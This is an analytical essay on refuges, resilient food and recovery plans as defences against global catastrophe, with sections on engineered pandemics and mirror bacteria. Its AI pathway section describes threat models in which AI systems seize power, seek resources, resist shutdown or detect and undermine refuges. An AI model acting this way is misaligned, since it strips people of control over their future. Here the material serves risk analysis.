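# Refuges, resilient food and recovery planning as protection against AI catastrophe

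## The measures and the ways AI could cause a catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or disables the systems most people depend on, whether or not humanity recovers. Governments can try to prevent such events and also prepare in case prevention fails. A resilience measure is anything people prepare in advance that helps them survive a global catastrophe or recover from it. The main physical examples are refuges, foods that do not depend on normal farming, backup power, backup communications and plans for rebuilding.

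Researchers developed most of these ideas for nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Some authors now also recommend them against catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Whether they would help depends on how the catastrophe would affect people. A sealed refuge may keep out a virus that a terrorist designed with the help of an AI system, just as it may keep out any other virus. It would not protect against a slow transfer of power from people to machines, which could happen without killing anyone.

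### The measures

A refuge is a place designed to make its occupants especially likely to survive a global catastrophe and help in the recovery. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) studied how refuges could keep a small population alive through a range of disasters. The population can be small because the aim is to keep humanity from dying out, which takes far fewer places than sheltering a city.

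Resilient foods are foods that people can produce in large amounts when normal farming fails. Examples include seaweed, mushrooms that grow on dead wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on methane. They are meant to supply calories for as long as farms produce too little, whereas stored food, the older solution, runs out.

Backup power means generators, solar panels, batteries and fuel that keep essential services going after the grid fails. Industry depends on electricity, so a grid that stayed down would probably stop most machinery. *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* starts from that scenario. Backup communications are radios and other links that work without the internet or the telephone network. People in regions with food would need them to find out where others are going hungry.

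Recovery planning is meant to help survivors rebuild. It covers who would take charge, who would own what, which seeds, tools and manuals to preserve, and where to keep them. Much of this costs little compared with a bunker, but it is hard to test whether the plans would work, because nobody has ever rebuilt an industrial civilisation from its remains.

### Where the proposals came from

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for refuges in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson 2007), a chapter in a 2008 collection on global catastrophic risks. The chapter begins with the statistics of past disasters. For many kinds of disaster, severity roughly follows a power law, in which the chance of an event more severe than s is proportional to s^−α. When α is below one, rare giant events account for most of the expected harm. Published estimates of α for deaths are 0.41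 for wars and 0.26 for whooping cough and measles. These estimates come from events far smaller than the ones Hanson was worried about, and he noted that other researchers dispute how far the pattern extends.

Hanson then argued that whether anyone survives an event of that size depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand it. If they differ little, a slightly larger disaster kills everyone, and only prevention helps. If they differ a lot, some disasters will leave a population near the minimum needed to continue the species, and a refuge could prevent extinction. He assumed a minimum of one hundred people living close together. He suggested adapting the bunkers that governments had built for nuclear war, or building new refuges for other disasters, which he pictured as "secret rooms deep in a mine".

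In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that even a very unlikely extinction may be worth a lot of effort to prevent, because preventing it protects all future lives. His worked example was the cost of stopping asteroid impacts, but he also recommended refuges.

Most research focused on prevention. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, criticized earlier work for neglecting what happens to the survivors of nuclear war, pandemics or ecological collapse. They argued that analyzing the stresses survivors would face could produce plans to put in place beforehand. Baum (2018) found that the field still often neglected resilience. He suspected that few of its scholars came from disciplines that study resilience, and that most attention had gone to preventing catastrophes altogether.

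The philosopher Karim Jebari took a different approach, relevant to AI, by focusing on extinction events that nobody has foreseen (Jebari 2014, *Existential Risks*). Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear power plants, where failures tend to come from causes that designers never considered. They respond by adding barriers, each sufficient on its own and independent of the others, so that the plant fails less harmfully whatever the cause. Jebari proposed an equivalent for humanity, isolated underground refuges that would be occupied at all times and have their own power and food. The refuges would also store databases of science, technology and culture, and manuals for making basic goods.

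Research on resilient food developed alongside this work. *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2014) covers the practical side of planning for a long interruption to food production. The hazards considered in *Feeding everyone* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2015) are a supervolcano, an asteroid or comet impact, nuclear winter, abrupt climate change, and weeds, pests or pathogens that destroy crops. Denkenberger and Pearce estimate that humanity could feed itself for five years on resilient foods, assuming that infrastructure, cooperation and trade do not break down on a massive scale. Some AI catastrophes would begin with such a breakdown.

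Neither Hanson nor Jebari named AI among the hazards. Jebari's reasoning still applies to AI, because he wanted a barrier that works without anyone knowing what it must stop. Independent barriers give good protection against accidents, but an AI system that plans against people might look for a way around them. Hanson described his analysis as very crude, and Jebari described his refuge as a conceptual sketch.

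### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines these outcomes, and what a resilience measure can achieve depends partly on which one is involved.

Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left some survivors would not be extinction. People live in very different places and vary in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what kills the last scattered groups as well as what destroys the cities.

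In a collapse without recovery, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. A collapse does not meet this definition if civilisation eventually recovers, however long that takes. Hanson, for example, estimated that a surviving band of hunter-gatherers, once they could share innovations and grow as early farmers did, would return to today's population and productivity within twenty thousand years.

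Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it. This could happen even if people remained numerous, healthy and rich. Delegating work to machines is not disempowerment as long as people can still change the objectives or take the work back.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate existential outcomes that follow a catastrophe from those that arrive without one. In simplified notation, let p be the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all the endpoints above, given that such a catastrophe happens. Let r be the probability of reaching one of those endpoints with no such catastrophe at all. Then

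total existential risk = p × (1 − Q) + r

Prevention lowers p, and resilience measures raise Q. If, for illustration, p is 10% and Q is 90%, the first term is 1%. Raising Q to 95% cuts it to 0.5%, as halving p would. But raising Q does not change r, which may be the larger term for some of the AI dangers below.

Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer none. They warn that the two kinds of effort are less separate in practice than in the formula, since the same institutions and infrastructure may serve both.

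### The AI pathways

In an AI-assisted pandemic, a person or group uses an AI system to help design, produce or release a pathogen. The system does what its user wants, and once the disease is spreading, it no longer depends on a computer. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce.

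Human misuse also includes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, in which attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs power grids, water supplies or telecommunications. Most deaths would come later and indirectly, as pumps, refrigeration and transport stopped. If electricity and the industry that depends on it fail over a very large area, this becomes an infrastructure-loss scenario.

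AI could also help start a war. An automated warning system might falsely report an attack, or a government might strike first because it fears a rival's lead in AI. The destruction would come from existing kinds of weapons, possibly nuclear ones. A large nuclear war could also be a sunlight-loss scenario, because it could put enough soot into the air to dim the sun and ruin harvests.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In a contained case, people regain control, but to do so they might have to switch off data centres and networks that hospitals, banks and food distribution rely on, and then get through weeks or months without them.

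An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems deliberately seize power from humans. Even without hatred or consciousness, a system might seek resources and resist shutdown because both help with some other objective, though not every capable system would necessarily do so. For refuges and stockpiles, a takeover differs from a pandemic or a war because the AI systems could find out about these preparations and act against them.

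Gradual disempowerment happens without an attack, as people and institutions hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better at making them. Each step may be sensible on its own, but over time AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and the institutions through which people once objected or changed course become less effective.

In the last pathway, a small group, such as a government faction or a company's leadership, uses AI systems under its control to seize power. Past usurpers needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. A group with enough capable and obedient AI systems might not need them. The rest of humanity would lose its influence to that group, perhaps within days and perhaps with little bloodshed.

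A real catastrophe might involve more than one pathway. An attack on the power grid could be the first step in a takeover, and a government that survived a pandemic might hand far more authority to AI during the emergency than it would in normal times.

### The wider meaning of societal resilience

Writers on AI policy often use the word "resilience" for something broader than bunkers and food. Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it while essential services keep running, recover afterwards, and adapt so that the next one does less damage. One way to resist biological attacks is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make genetic material to order check each request for dangerous sequences. Quarantines and contact tracing help society absorb an outbreak, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics help it recover, and stronger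 international rules help it adapt. Their definition also covers incident response after cyberattacks, media literacy courses that teach people to recognise AI-generated content, and retraining for workers who lose their jobs.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures by where they intervene in a chain of events: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and then wider damage. Adaptation, in this framework, takes the first two steps as given and acts on the rest. If terrorists use AI to attack a power grid, for example, better detection of intrusions makes the attempt harder, AI-assisted cyber defence makes it less likely to succeed, and spare grid capacity and plans for rapid repair limit the damage if it does. Resilience is society's capacity to keep making such adjustments.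 *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the co-authors, cites road safety as a precedent, where deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles was still growing.

The physical measures only partly overlap with this programme. Spare grid capacity and medical stockpiles belong to both. But DNA synthesis screening works by preventing a pandemic, and media literacy would do little to help people in a food shortage. Bengio and colleagues include neither refuges nor resilient foods among their examples. A government could therefore spend heavily on "AI resilience" and still have no plan for feeding its population without electricity.

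The evidence is thin even for the broader programme. Bengio and colleagues judged current efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". They found that procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. They also found little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against harms from AI, and many of their examples come from hazards that did not involve AI. Any single company or agency, they noted, has reason to spend too little on resilience because the benefits spread across a whole society.

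## When a safeguard against catastrophe pays off

A refuge helps humanity recover only under fairly narrow conditions. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, described building one as a bet that three things will all turn out to be true:

1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover, and people outside could not have managed without them.

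If any of these fails, Beckstead saw no special reason to build the refuge. The requirement about people outside is easy to forget. A bunker could keep its occupants alive through a famine and still make no difference to humanity's prospects, because enough farmers and fishing crews elsewhere survived too.

### Which catastrophes leave room for a refuge

Beckstead collected the catastrophes that earlier authors had proposed and sorted them into six groups. He asked whether refuges would help if these catastrophes happened, but did not estimate how likely they were.

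In an overkill scenario, the catastrophe is so destructive that people in refuges die too. Beckstead's examples include self-replicating nanomachines that consume the living world and physics experiments that go disastrously wrong. In an underkill scenario, so many people, resources and skills survive that refuges make no difference. Beckstead put earthquakes in this second group, although Hanson had counted them among the disasters for which refuges might matter. Hanson relied on a power law for earthquakes, but rock breaks under enough pressure, which seems to limit earthquakes to a magnitude not much above 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and came nowhere near being a global catastrophe.

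Other catastrophes would damage the environment permanently or for a very long time, as a supernova or severe climate change might. Waiting underground is little use if conditions outside do not improve.

The case for refuges would be strongest if their occupants were the only survivors of a period of intense destruction. Advocates had placed much of their hope in such scenarios, but Beckstead found only two candidates. The first was a pandemic engineered to kill everybody, though he doubted that a refuge's occupants would be the only survivors, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and people in existing bunkers would also be hard to reach. The second was a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon with a casing that turns into a long-lived radioactive form of cobalt. The radiation might take decades to fall to a survivable level, so a refuge with an unusually large food supply could outlast everyone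 else. But nobody is publicly known to have built such a bomb, and a 1950 analysis found it unlikely that the material would spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

In a global food crisis where dust in the atmosphere or damage to infrastructure stops normal food production, the world would still have grain stores, livestock, fisheries and wild animals. A refuge would add almost nothing to that supply, but its secrecy might help. If there were enough food for some people but not for all, fighting or pressure to share equally could leave too little for anyone, and a hidden refuge might avoid both. Beckstead pointed out that a small armed group could get the same result by seizing and holding some grain elevators.

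The last group is social collapse, in which Beckstead expected a fair number of people to survive, probably more than one in 10,000, with most houses, farms and mines still standing. A refuge would again hold a tiny fraction of the world's people and supplies. Its advantage would be that its food, tools and trained people were in one place and its members could already work together, while other survivors were scattered.

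Beckstead thought refuges were most promising for food crises and social collapse, though he was somewhat doubtful about both. Jebari wanted refuges as a barrier against extinction events that nobody has foreseen. Beckstead answered that unforeseen catastrophes will probably resemble the known ones. Most will be too destructive or not destructive enough for refuges to make a difference, or will do their damage through hunger and collapse. This argument is weaker than his arguments about particular hazards, because it generalises from dangers that people had already thought of.

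He ended by conjecturing, without detailed argument, that more could come from ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, from adding to the skills, capital and food that survivors would need, or from testing ways to scale up food production quickly.

### Where AI fits in

Beckstead's analysis covers runaway AI in only a sentence or two. He classed it as an overkill scenario, like an alien invasion, because both involve "very powerful hostile forces" that could probably destroy any survivors easily. He did not distinguish between kinds of AI catastrophe.

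AI catastrophes would fall into several of Beckstead's six categories. A pandemic that terrorists designed with an AI system belongs with other engineered pandemics. A nuclear war that began with an automated false alarm could lead to a food crisis, and so could an AI-assisted attack that disabled the power grid and the industries farming relies on. Gradual disempowerment does not appear in any of the categories. Beckstead left out slow cultural change and the rise of totalitarian regimes because he thought "catastrophe" was not a natural word for them and refuges would be of limited use against them.

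Even a takeover may not always be overkill, which requires an AI system with both the means and a reason to track down the last survivors. If the system takes power but leaves most people alive, people in a refuge survive too, but they have no obvious advantage in regaining control. The refuge then fails because it does not help with recovery, and making it deeper or better stocked would not fix that.

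### Prevention, response and resilience

Beckstead's analysis starts after the catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) covers the whole course of events and describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from occurring, response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction.

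A danger has to get through all three layers to cause extinction. If c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Because the three chances multiply, halving any one halves the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relative rather than absolute changes. Suppose c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 2%. Lowering c by one percentage point cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth, while lowering e by the same amount cuts it in half.

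When a catastrophe is almost certain to get past a safeguard, halving that chance is usually hard. A catastrophe caused by a large asteroid impact will almost certainly be global, so there is little point in paying for a response between the impact and the worldwide damage. The money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and to securing food for afterwards. Where every safeguard has a decent chance of working, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour spending on all of them, because the cheapest improvements to each run out. This advice assumes a fairly large budget, since a small one might run out while one safeguard was still the best buy.

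How well the resilience layer works depends on how the danger reaches the last people. An engineered virus travels with its human carriers, so it may miss an isolated, self-sufficient community. A nuclear winter threatens people everywhere by ruining harvests, but a self-sufficient shelter may still help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the AI example of a system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. They call this an agency risk, meaning that someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody and may anticipate how people plan to survive.

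If such a system has already taken power, e is probably close to 100%, and the asteroid reasoning would favour prevention and early response. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested that Jebari's underground refuges might help against agency risks as well as pandemics. Beckstead was less hopeful about runaway AI.

The layers overlap. Resilient foods could keep billions from starving after a nuclear war, which would count as response, or keep the last survivors alive, which would count as resilience. Measures can also interfere with each other. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. The scheme covers only extinction, so it leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose their influence.

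### Adding up the risk across pathways

The formula from Sienicki and Sienicki calculates the chance of an existential outcome by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance of not recovering from it, then adding the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe. It follows from the rules of probability and would hold whatever the causes were, so it cannot be used to show that a particular measure works.

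The table below uses invented numbers to show how the parts interact. It covers five AI pathways and assumes that at most one of them happens, so their risks can be added. For each pathway, it lists the chance that it happens, the chance that it becomes permanent if it does, and the share of that second chance that resilience measures would remove. The pandemic has a 2% chance of happening and a 10% chance of becoming permanent if it does, which gives an existential risk of 0.2%. Removing 30% of that risk lowers it by 0.06 percentage points.

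| Pathway (all numbers invented) | Chance it happens | Chance it becomes permanent | Existential risk, in points | Share removed by resilience | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure attack | 3% | 2% | 0.06 | 50% | 0.030 |
| Pandemic | 2% | 10% | 0.20 | 30% | 0.060 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 5% | 0.05 | 40% | 0.020 |
| Takeover | 5% | 90% | 4.50 | 1% | 0.045 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 5% | 80% | 4.00 | 0% | 0 |
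| Total | | | 8.81 | | 0.155 |

The measures help on four of the five pathways, and on three of them they remove between 30% and 50% of the existential risk. Yet the total falls only from 8.81 to about 8.66 points, less than 2%. Even perfect measures against infrastructure attacks, pandemics and nuclear war would lower the total by only 0.31 points, because those pathways contribute so little to it. A prevention programme that lowered the chance of takeover from 5% to 4.83% would reduce the total as much as all the resilience measures in the table.

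Reducing takeover risk accounts for 29% of the gain, even though the measures remove only 1% of that risk. If they removed none of it, the total gain would drop to 0.11 points. If they removed 5%, the gain would be 0.335 points, and two thirds of it would come from takeover. The total gain therefore depends heavily on whether the effect on takeover is zero or just small, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could distinguish 0% from 1%.

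The conclusion also depends on how likely takeover and disempowerment are. Someone who gives each a 0.5% chance, and accepts the other numbers, would put the total existential risk at 1.16%. The measures would then reduce that risk by about 0.11 percentage points, or a tenth of the total. People can therefore agree about what refuges and food reserves do but disagree about whether they are an important answer to AI risk.

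Real pathways overlap, so their risks cannot simply be added. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combined three estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Adding these would give 18%. Instead, they assumed that the risks are independent and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one, 90%, 97% and 95%. This gives about an 83% chance of avoiding all three and a 17% chance of suffering at least one. The correction is small here but grows when the risks are larger. The calculation also does not account for one catastrophe leading to another.

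Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging a policy by the odds of recovery alone, because a policy can make the world safer while lowering those odds. In the table, the four pathways that involve a catastrophe have a combined chance of 11%, and humanity would recover from 56% of those catastrophes without resilience measures. If better cybersecurity prevented every infrastructure attack, total risk would fall slightly. But the recovery rate among the remaining catastrophes would drop to 41%, because the attacks were the easiest to recover from.

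### If the aim is to save lives

The figures so far count only permanent outcomes. A government might care more about how many people die, which would change the order of the pathways. The next table adds an invented death toll for each pathway and assumes, for simplicity, that the measures reduce deaths and existential risk by the same proportion. For an infrastructure attack, 3% × 2 billion × 50% gives 30 million expected lives saved.

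| Pathway (all numbers invented) | Deaths if it happens | Expected lives saved | Gain in existential risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure attack | 2 billion | 30 million | 0.030 |
| Nuclear war | 3 billion | 12 million | 0.020 |
| Pandemic | 1 billion | 6 million | 0.060 |
| Takeover | 8 billion | 4 million | 0.045 |
| Gradual disempowerment | none | 0 | 0 |

Infrastructure attacks and nuclear war now rank highest, though they ranked behind pandemics and AI takeover when the measure was existential risk. Takeover's share of the benefit falls from 29% to about 8%, so it matters much less whether resilience has a tiny effect on takeover, which is disputed.

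The gap between AI risk and nuclear risk depends on which outcomes are counted. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, a hundredfold difference. He also puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, which implies that about one such war in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley instead count events that kill at least five billion people, and they treat a full-scale nuclear war as one of them. By that count, AI's 10% is only twice nuclear war's 5%.

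The best measures change with the pathway. A refuge for a hundred people saves at most a hundred lives, however much it improves humanity's chance of survival, so the table's assumption of equal shares is badly wrong for refuges. Shulman and Thornley classify refuges as "pure longtermist goods", which improve humanity's long-term prospects without doing much for people alive today. Beckstead likewise expected refuges to have an unimpressive cost per life saved, but thought they might have an impressive cost per future generation that gets to exist. Food production that could feed billions through a nuclear winter would do well by either standard, if it worked.

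In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Vasco Grilo (2024) argued that saving lives in ordinary years also benefits the distant future. He assumed that a life is worth more to the future when fewer people are left, so saving one person after the population has shrunk to a thousandth of its size is worth a thousand times as much as saving one today. But catastrophes that severe are rarer, and in his model their rarity outweighs the extra value.

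Let x be the population before a catastrophe divided by the population after it. If x follows a power law with exponent α, its probability density is proportional to x^−(α+1). Multiplying this by the value of saving a life, taken to be x, gives x^−α, which shrinks as the catastrophe gets worse. Grilo derived α from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a 9.05% chance that a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. With the resulting α of 0.153, preparing to save a life after a catastrophe that leaves a thousandth of the population is worth about 35% as much as preparing to save one in normal times. The tournament's experts gave chances of 20% and 6%, which raise the figure to 56%. Grilo concluded that prevention may deserve more money than response, and response more than resilience.

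In a comment on the essay, Cotton-Barratt objected that its result depended largely on the power law. The largest events sometimes come from a mechanism that plays no part in smaller ones, in which case extrapolating from the smaller events makes the largest look too rare. He thought a powerful new technology could be such a mechanism. Grilo replied that saving a life would be equally valuable at every level of severity under a heavier-tailed distribution that gives every tenfold drop in population the same probability. However, he believed that this distribution greatly overstates the extreme cases. There are no data on catastrophes of that size, so the choice between the two distributions depends on theory.

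## Refuges and engineered pandemics

Engineered pandemics are the strongest case for refuges. A pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, so a physical barrier can work even against a new disease. A pandemic that infects only people also leaves farms, mines and power stations intact for the survivors. Natural diseases make a weaker case because humanity survived smallpox, tuberculosis and plague without modern medicine, whereas someone who designs a pathogen could be trying to kill everybody.

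In *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, Zhang and Karpur (2022), two members of a small working group, appealed for people and money to build refuges. They presented refuges as a strategy against non-agentic threats, meaning dangers without goals of their own. A virus is non-agentic even if a terrorist made it. They wanted refuges to protect a small group who could help with recovery, to give scientists a safe place to develop medicines during an outbreak, and to preserve cosmopolitan values after a collapse. The project still needed a leader, detailed technical requirements and more funders.

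### Getting in, staying in and coming out

Distance alone may protect a remote community from a disease that spreads only from person to person. If the air outside could carry the pathogen, a refuge also needs filters and positive pressure. Fans push filtered air in until the pressure inside is slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any small gap. Water must be sterile, and waste pipes must let nothing back in.

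People have lived in isolation from pathogens. *The four pillars*, an essay on defence against biological attack, gives the example of David Vetter, a child with severe immune deficiencies who survived for 12 years in a sterile room and a plastic bubble. He depended on healthy people outside for supplies, but the occupants of a refuge might have no one outside to supply them.

People must also enter a refuge before they catch the disease. A pandemic usually gives more warning than a missile attack, but some pathogens could spread widely before anyone fell ill, and one infected person might then doom the whole refuge. Jebari's proposal to keep refuges occupied at all times avoids a last-minute rush, but crews would still have to change over, and each newcomer could bring the infection in.

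Better monitoring would give people more time. *The four pillars* considers a disease whose cases double every three days. If monitoring finds it when 0.1% of the world's population has caught it, about ten doublings remain before it reaches everyone, which leaves about a month. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, proposes two monitoring systems for the United States. One would analyse genetic material from 10,000 volunteers' nasal swabs every day, and the other would do the same with aircraft waste at ten international airports. Neither would require knowing in advance which pathogen to look for. The study estimates that each would cost roughly $130 million a year.

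The number of people a refuge needs depends on its purpose. Hanson's minimum of one hundred was meant for human survival, and Matheny noted that fewer than a hundred founders first populated the Americas and Polynesia. But a hundred people cannot run an industrial economy, and Hanson doubted they could sustain even a farming society. He suggested filling a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. Such a group might save the species but would do little to preserve modern technology.

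The occupants have to come out before they run out of food, but if they leave too early, they may all catch the disease. A pathogen that can live only in people should die out once nobody carries it, but the occupants would need some way to know that this had happened. Patel and colleagues instead assume that physical defences protect the population until drugs or vaccines are ready. That requires working laboratories, either inside a refuge or in a country that has kept the disease out.

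### Bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples

Many places already provide some of the protection a refuge would. Beckstead surveyed them to find out how much a purpose-built refuge would add. The table shows the main ones, with figures from 2014 or earlier. The private shelters' capacities and durations are the companies' own claims.

| Place | People | How long they could stay | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
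| Swiss communal bunkers | The whole population, then 7.6 million, with a million spaces to spare | 4.5 months on stored food | Mostly public |
| Radius Engineering's private shelters | 8 to 200 in each, about 10,000 in total | 6 months to 5 years | $17,000 to $80,000 a person |
| Vivos's private shelters | 1,000 in each, 6,000 planned | 1 year on stored food | $50,000 a place |
| US nuclear submarines | Over 100 in each of 59 vessels | More than 90 days under water | Already in service |
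| Largely uncontacted peoples | More than 100 groups | Indefinitely | None |

At least nine countries also have bunkers meant to keep their governments running after a nuclear attack. Much about the American bunkers is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long they would last. Their managers had begun to plan for pandemic influenza by the time of Beckstead's survey. One of them, Mount Weather, was originally all-male, so its occupants could not have repopulated the world on their own.

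The Swiss shelters and similar ones in Finland protect against biological and chemical weapons as well as bombs. They could save millions of people, but according to *The four pillars* they would cover only about 0.2% of humanity. Their food would last a few months, which might be enough to sit out the first wave of a disease but not to wait a year for a vaccine.

When an outbreak begins, the crew of a submarine at sea is already sealed in. Leaving isolation safely is harder for them than for people in most bunkers, because the submarine must return for supplies after a few months and every port might be infected. Beckstead also questioned whether submarine crews had a suitable mix of men and women to start a new population.

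### Islands

An island nation can hold millions of people, along with the farms, hospitals and universities they already use. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) looked for places from which people could rebuild a large technological society. They ranked 20 island nations, and New Zealand came second, according to the University of Otago, where Wilson works. ScienceAlert reported that they left out small islands because a tiny population without a wide range of technical experts might survive but could not rebuild effectively.

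A follow-up study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 indices into a score between 0 and 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. Japan and Cuba came next, according to a Newswise summary, which lists education, military capability, climate vulnerability and health security among the factors. The scores rank countries and are not probabilities of survival, and different indices or weights could change the order.

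Islands did relatively well during Covid-19, and how well they did early on was related to how many visitors they normally received and how far they were from the nearest landmass. Their experience is evidence that closing a border can work. But Covid-19 killed a small fraction of the people it infected, and ships kept carrying fuel, medicines and spare parts. An island that shut itself off from a far deadlier disease might lose all of these supplies, because its trading partners would be collapsing.

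Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, found that New Zealand's energy supply is precarious in some respects and that the country cannot manufacture all the essential components it needs. They warned that failures in such systems could lead to rapid social breakdown, even if the country had enough food. Their study concerned sun-reducing catastrophes, but closing the border during a pandemic would strain the same systems.

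A border also has to close before the disease arrives. Boyd and Wilson listed the speed of closure among the questions their ranking left largely unexplored. Another was whether to focus on parts of countries, such as Tasmania, Hokkaido or New Zealand's South Island. A government might be able to protect one of these even after the disease had reached the country's largest cities. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, counted protection against biological risks among the advantages of islands, but noted that birds could carry a disease across the sea.

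### Would anyone else survive?

Beckstead doubted that people in a refuge would be the only survivors, mainly because a hundred or more peoples live with little or no outside contact. Many of them have no resistance to diseases common elsewhere, so contact with an infected outsider could be disastrous. But their isolation makes them hard to infect, and they know how to live without modern technology. To kill everyone, an attacker would have to make a special effort to reach these groups, or the pathogen would have to spread through animals or the environment. Beckstead accepted that this was possible and made an exception for a pathogen designed to reach everyone.

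Beckstead also considered a weaker claim, that people in refuges might be the only survivors able to rebuild an advanced civilisation. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that industrial society grew out of a particular scientific culture in Europe and might otherwise never have appeared. If he is right, humanity could survive in the Amazon and never industrialise again. Beckstead thought this might be the most plausible way for refuges to matter after intense destruction, though survivors with the right culture could still fail to rebuild.

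The island studies support this argument by treating technical skills as something that needs protecting, but they also weaken it. If Australia kept the disease out, it would preserve far more of those skills than any bunker could, and the bunker would add almost nothing. A bunker in Europe or America is therefore mainly insurance against the islands failing. Its value depends on how likely they are all to fail together, which nobody has estimated.

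Matt Boyd said in Newshub's *New Zealand could save humanity from extinction level pandemic* (2019) that the worst case could be the release of several engineered organisms at once. Beckstead had left combined catastrophes out of his analysis because several independent disasters are very unlikely to coincide. That reasoning does not cover an attacker who deliberately releases several pathogens together. Connected countries would then probably have fewer survivors, and island governments would have more chances to make a mistake at the border. But if every pathogen travels only with people, an isolated community escapes all of them just as it would escape one. Multiple pathogens therefore make a refuge for skilled people more valuable, but they do not give much reason to expect extinction.

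### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth mostly uses only one. Mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical, would use the opposite forms. Some biologists worry that immune systems would fail to fight them and that few natural enemies would keep their numbers down. In the worst case described in *The four pillars*, everyone would be as vulnerable as a patient with a severely weakened immune system, and one organism could kill people, animals and plants, persist in soil and dust, and spread around the world within months.

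This would remove the main reason for Beckstead's doubt. Dust could carry the bacteria to uncontacted peoples and across a closed border, and a submarine crew would be safe only until they surfaced. People behind very good filters might be the only survivors. Mirror bacteria come close to the exception he allowed, a pathogen that reaches everyone through the environment.

Refuges might still fail to save humanity from mirror bacteria, which might also do the kind of lasting environmental damage that Beckstead thought refuges could do little about. If the bacteria remained in the soil and killed crops, going outside could be as dangerous after five years as after one. Designers of protection against mirror bacteria mostly accept this, and aim to keep people alive and essential services running while others look for a way to live outside again. The value of a refuge would then depend on whether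 such a way exists and whether the survivors have the laboratories to find it.

### A plastic shelter for a contaminated world

The most detailed low-cost design comes from Ulrik Horn, who has started a company and is considering selling the shelters. In *Last Line of Defense*, Horn describes an inflatable plastic room with an airlock, air filters and positive pressure. It would stand inside a garage, barn or warehouse, because strong gusts could otherwise overcome the pressure and push outside air in.

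Horn began with how clean the air would have to be. He allowed four people 160 cubic metres of air a day, twice what he thought they would need at most. Over a year this comes to 58,400 cubic metres, which he rounded up to 100,000. The highest concentration he found for ordinary microbes, recorded during dust storms, was about 10 million per cubic metre. If mirror bacteria were that common all year, the number arriving at the filters would be

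100,000 × 10,000,000 = 10¹², or one trillion

Horn assumed that a single bacterium getting inside could kill everyone, and he wanted the chance of this to be at most 1%. To meet that limit, the filters must let through no more than one bacterium in 10¹⁴. Engineers call this a 14-log reduction, since each "log" is a tenfold reduction.

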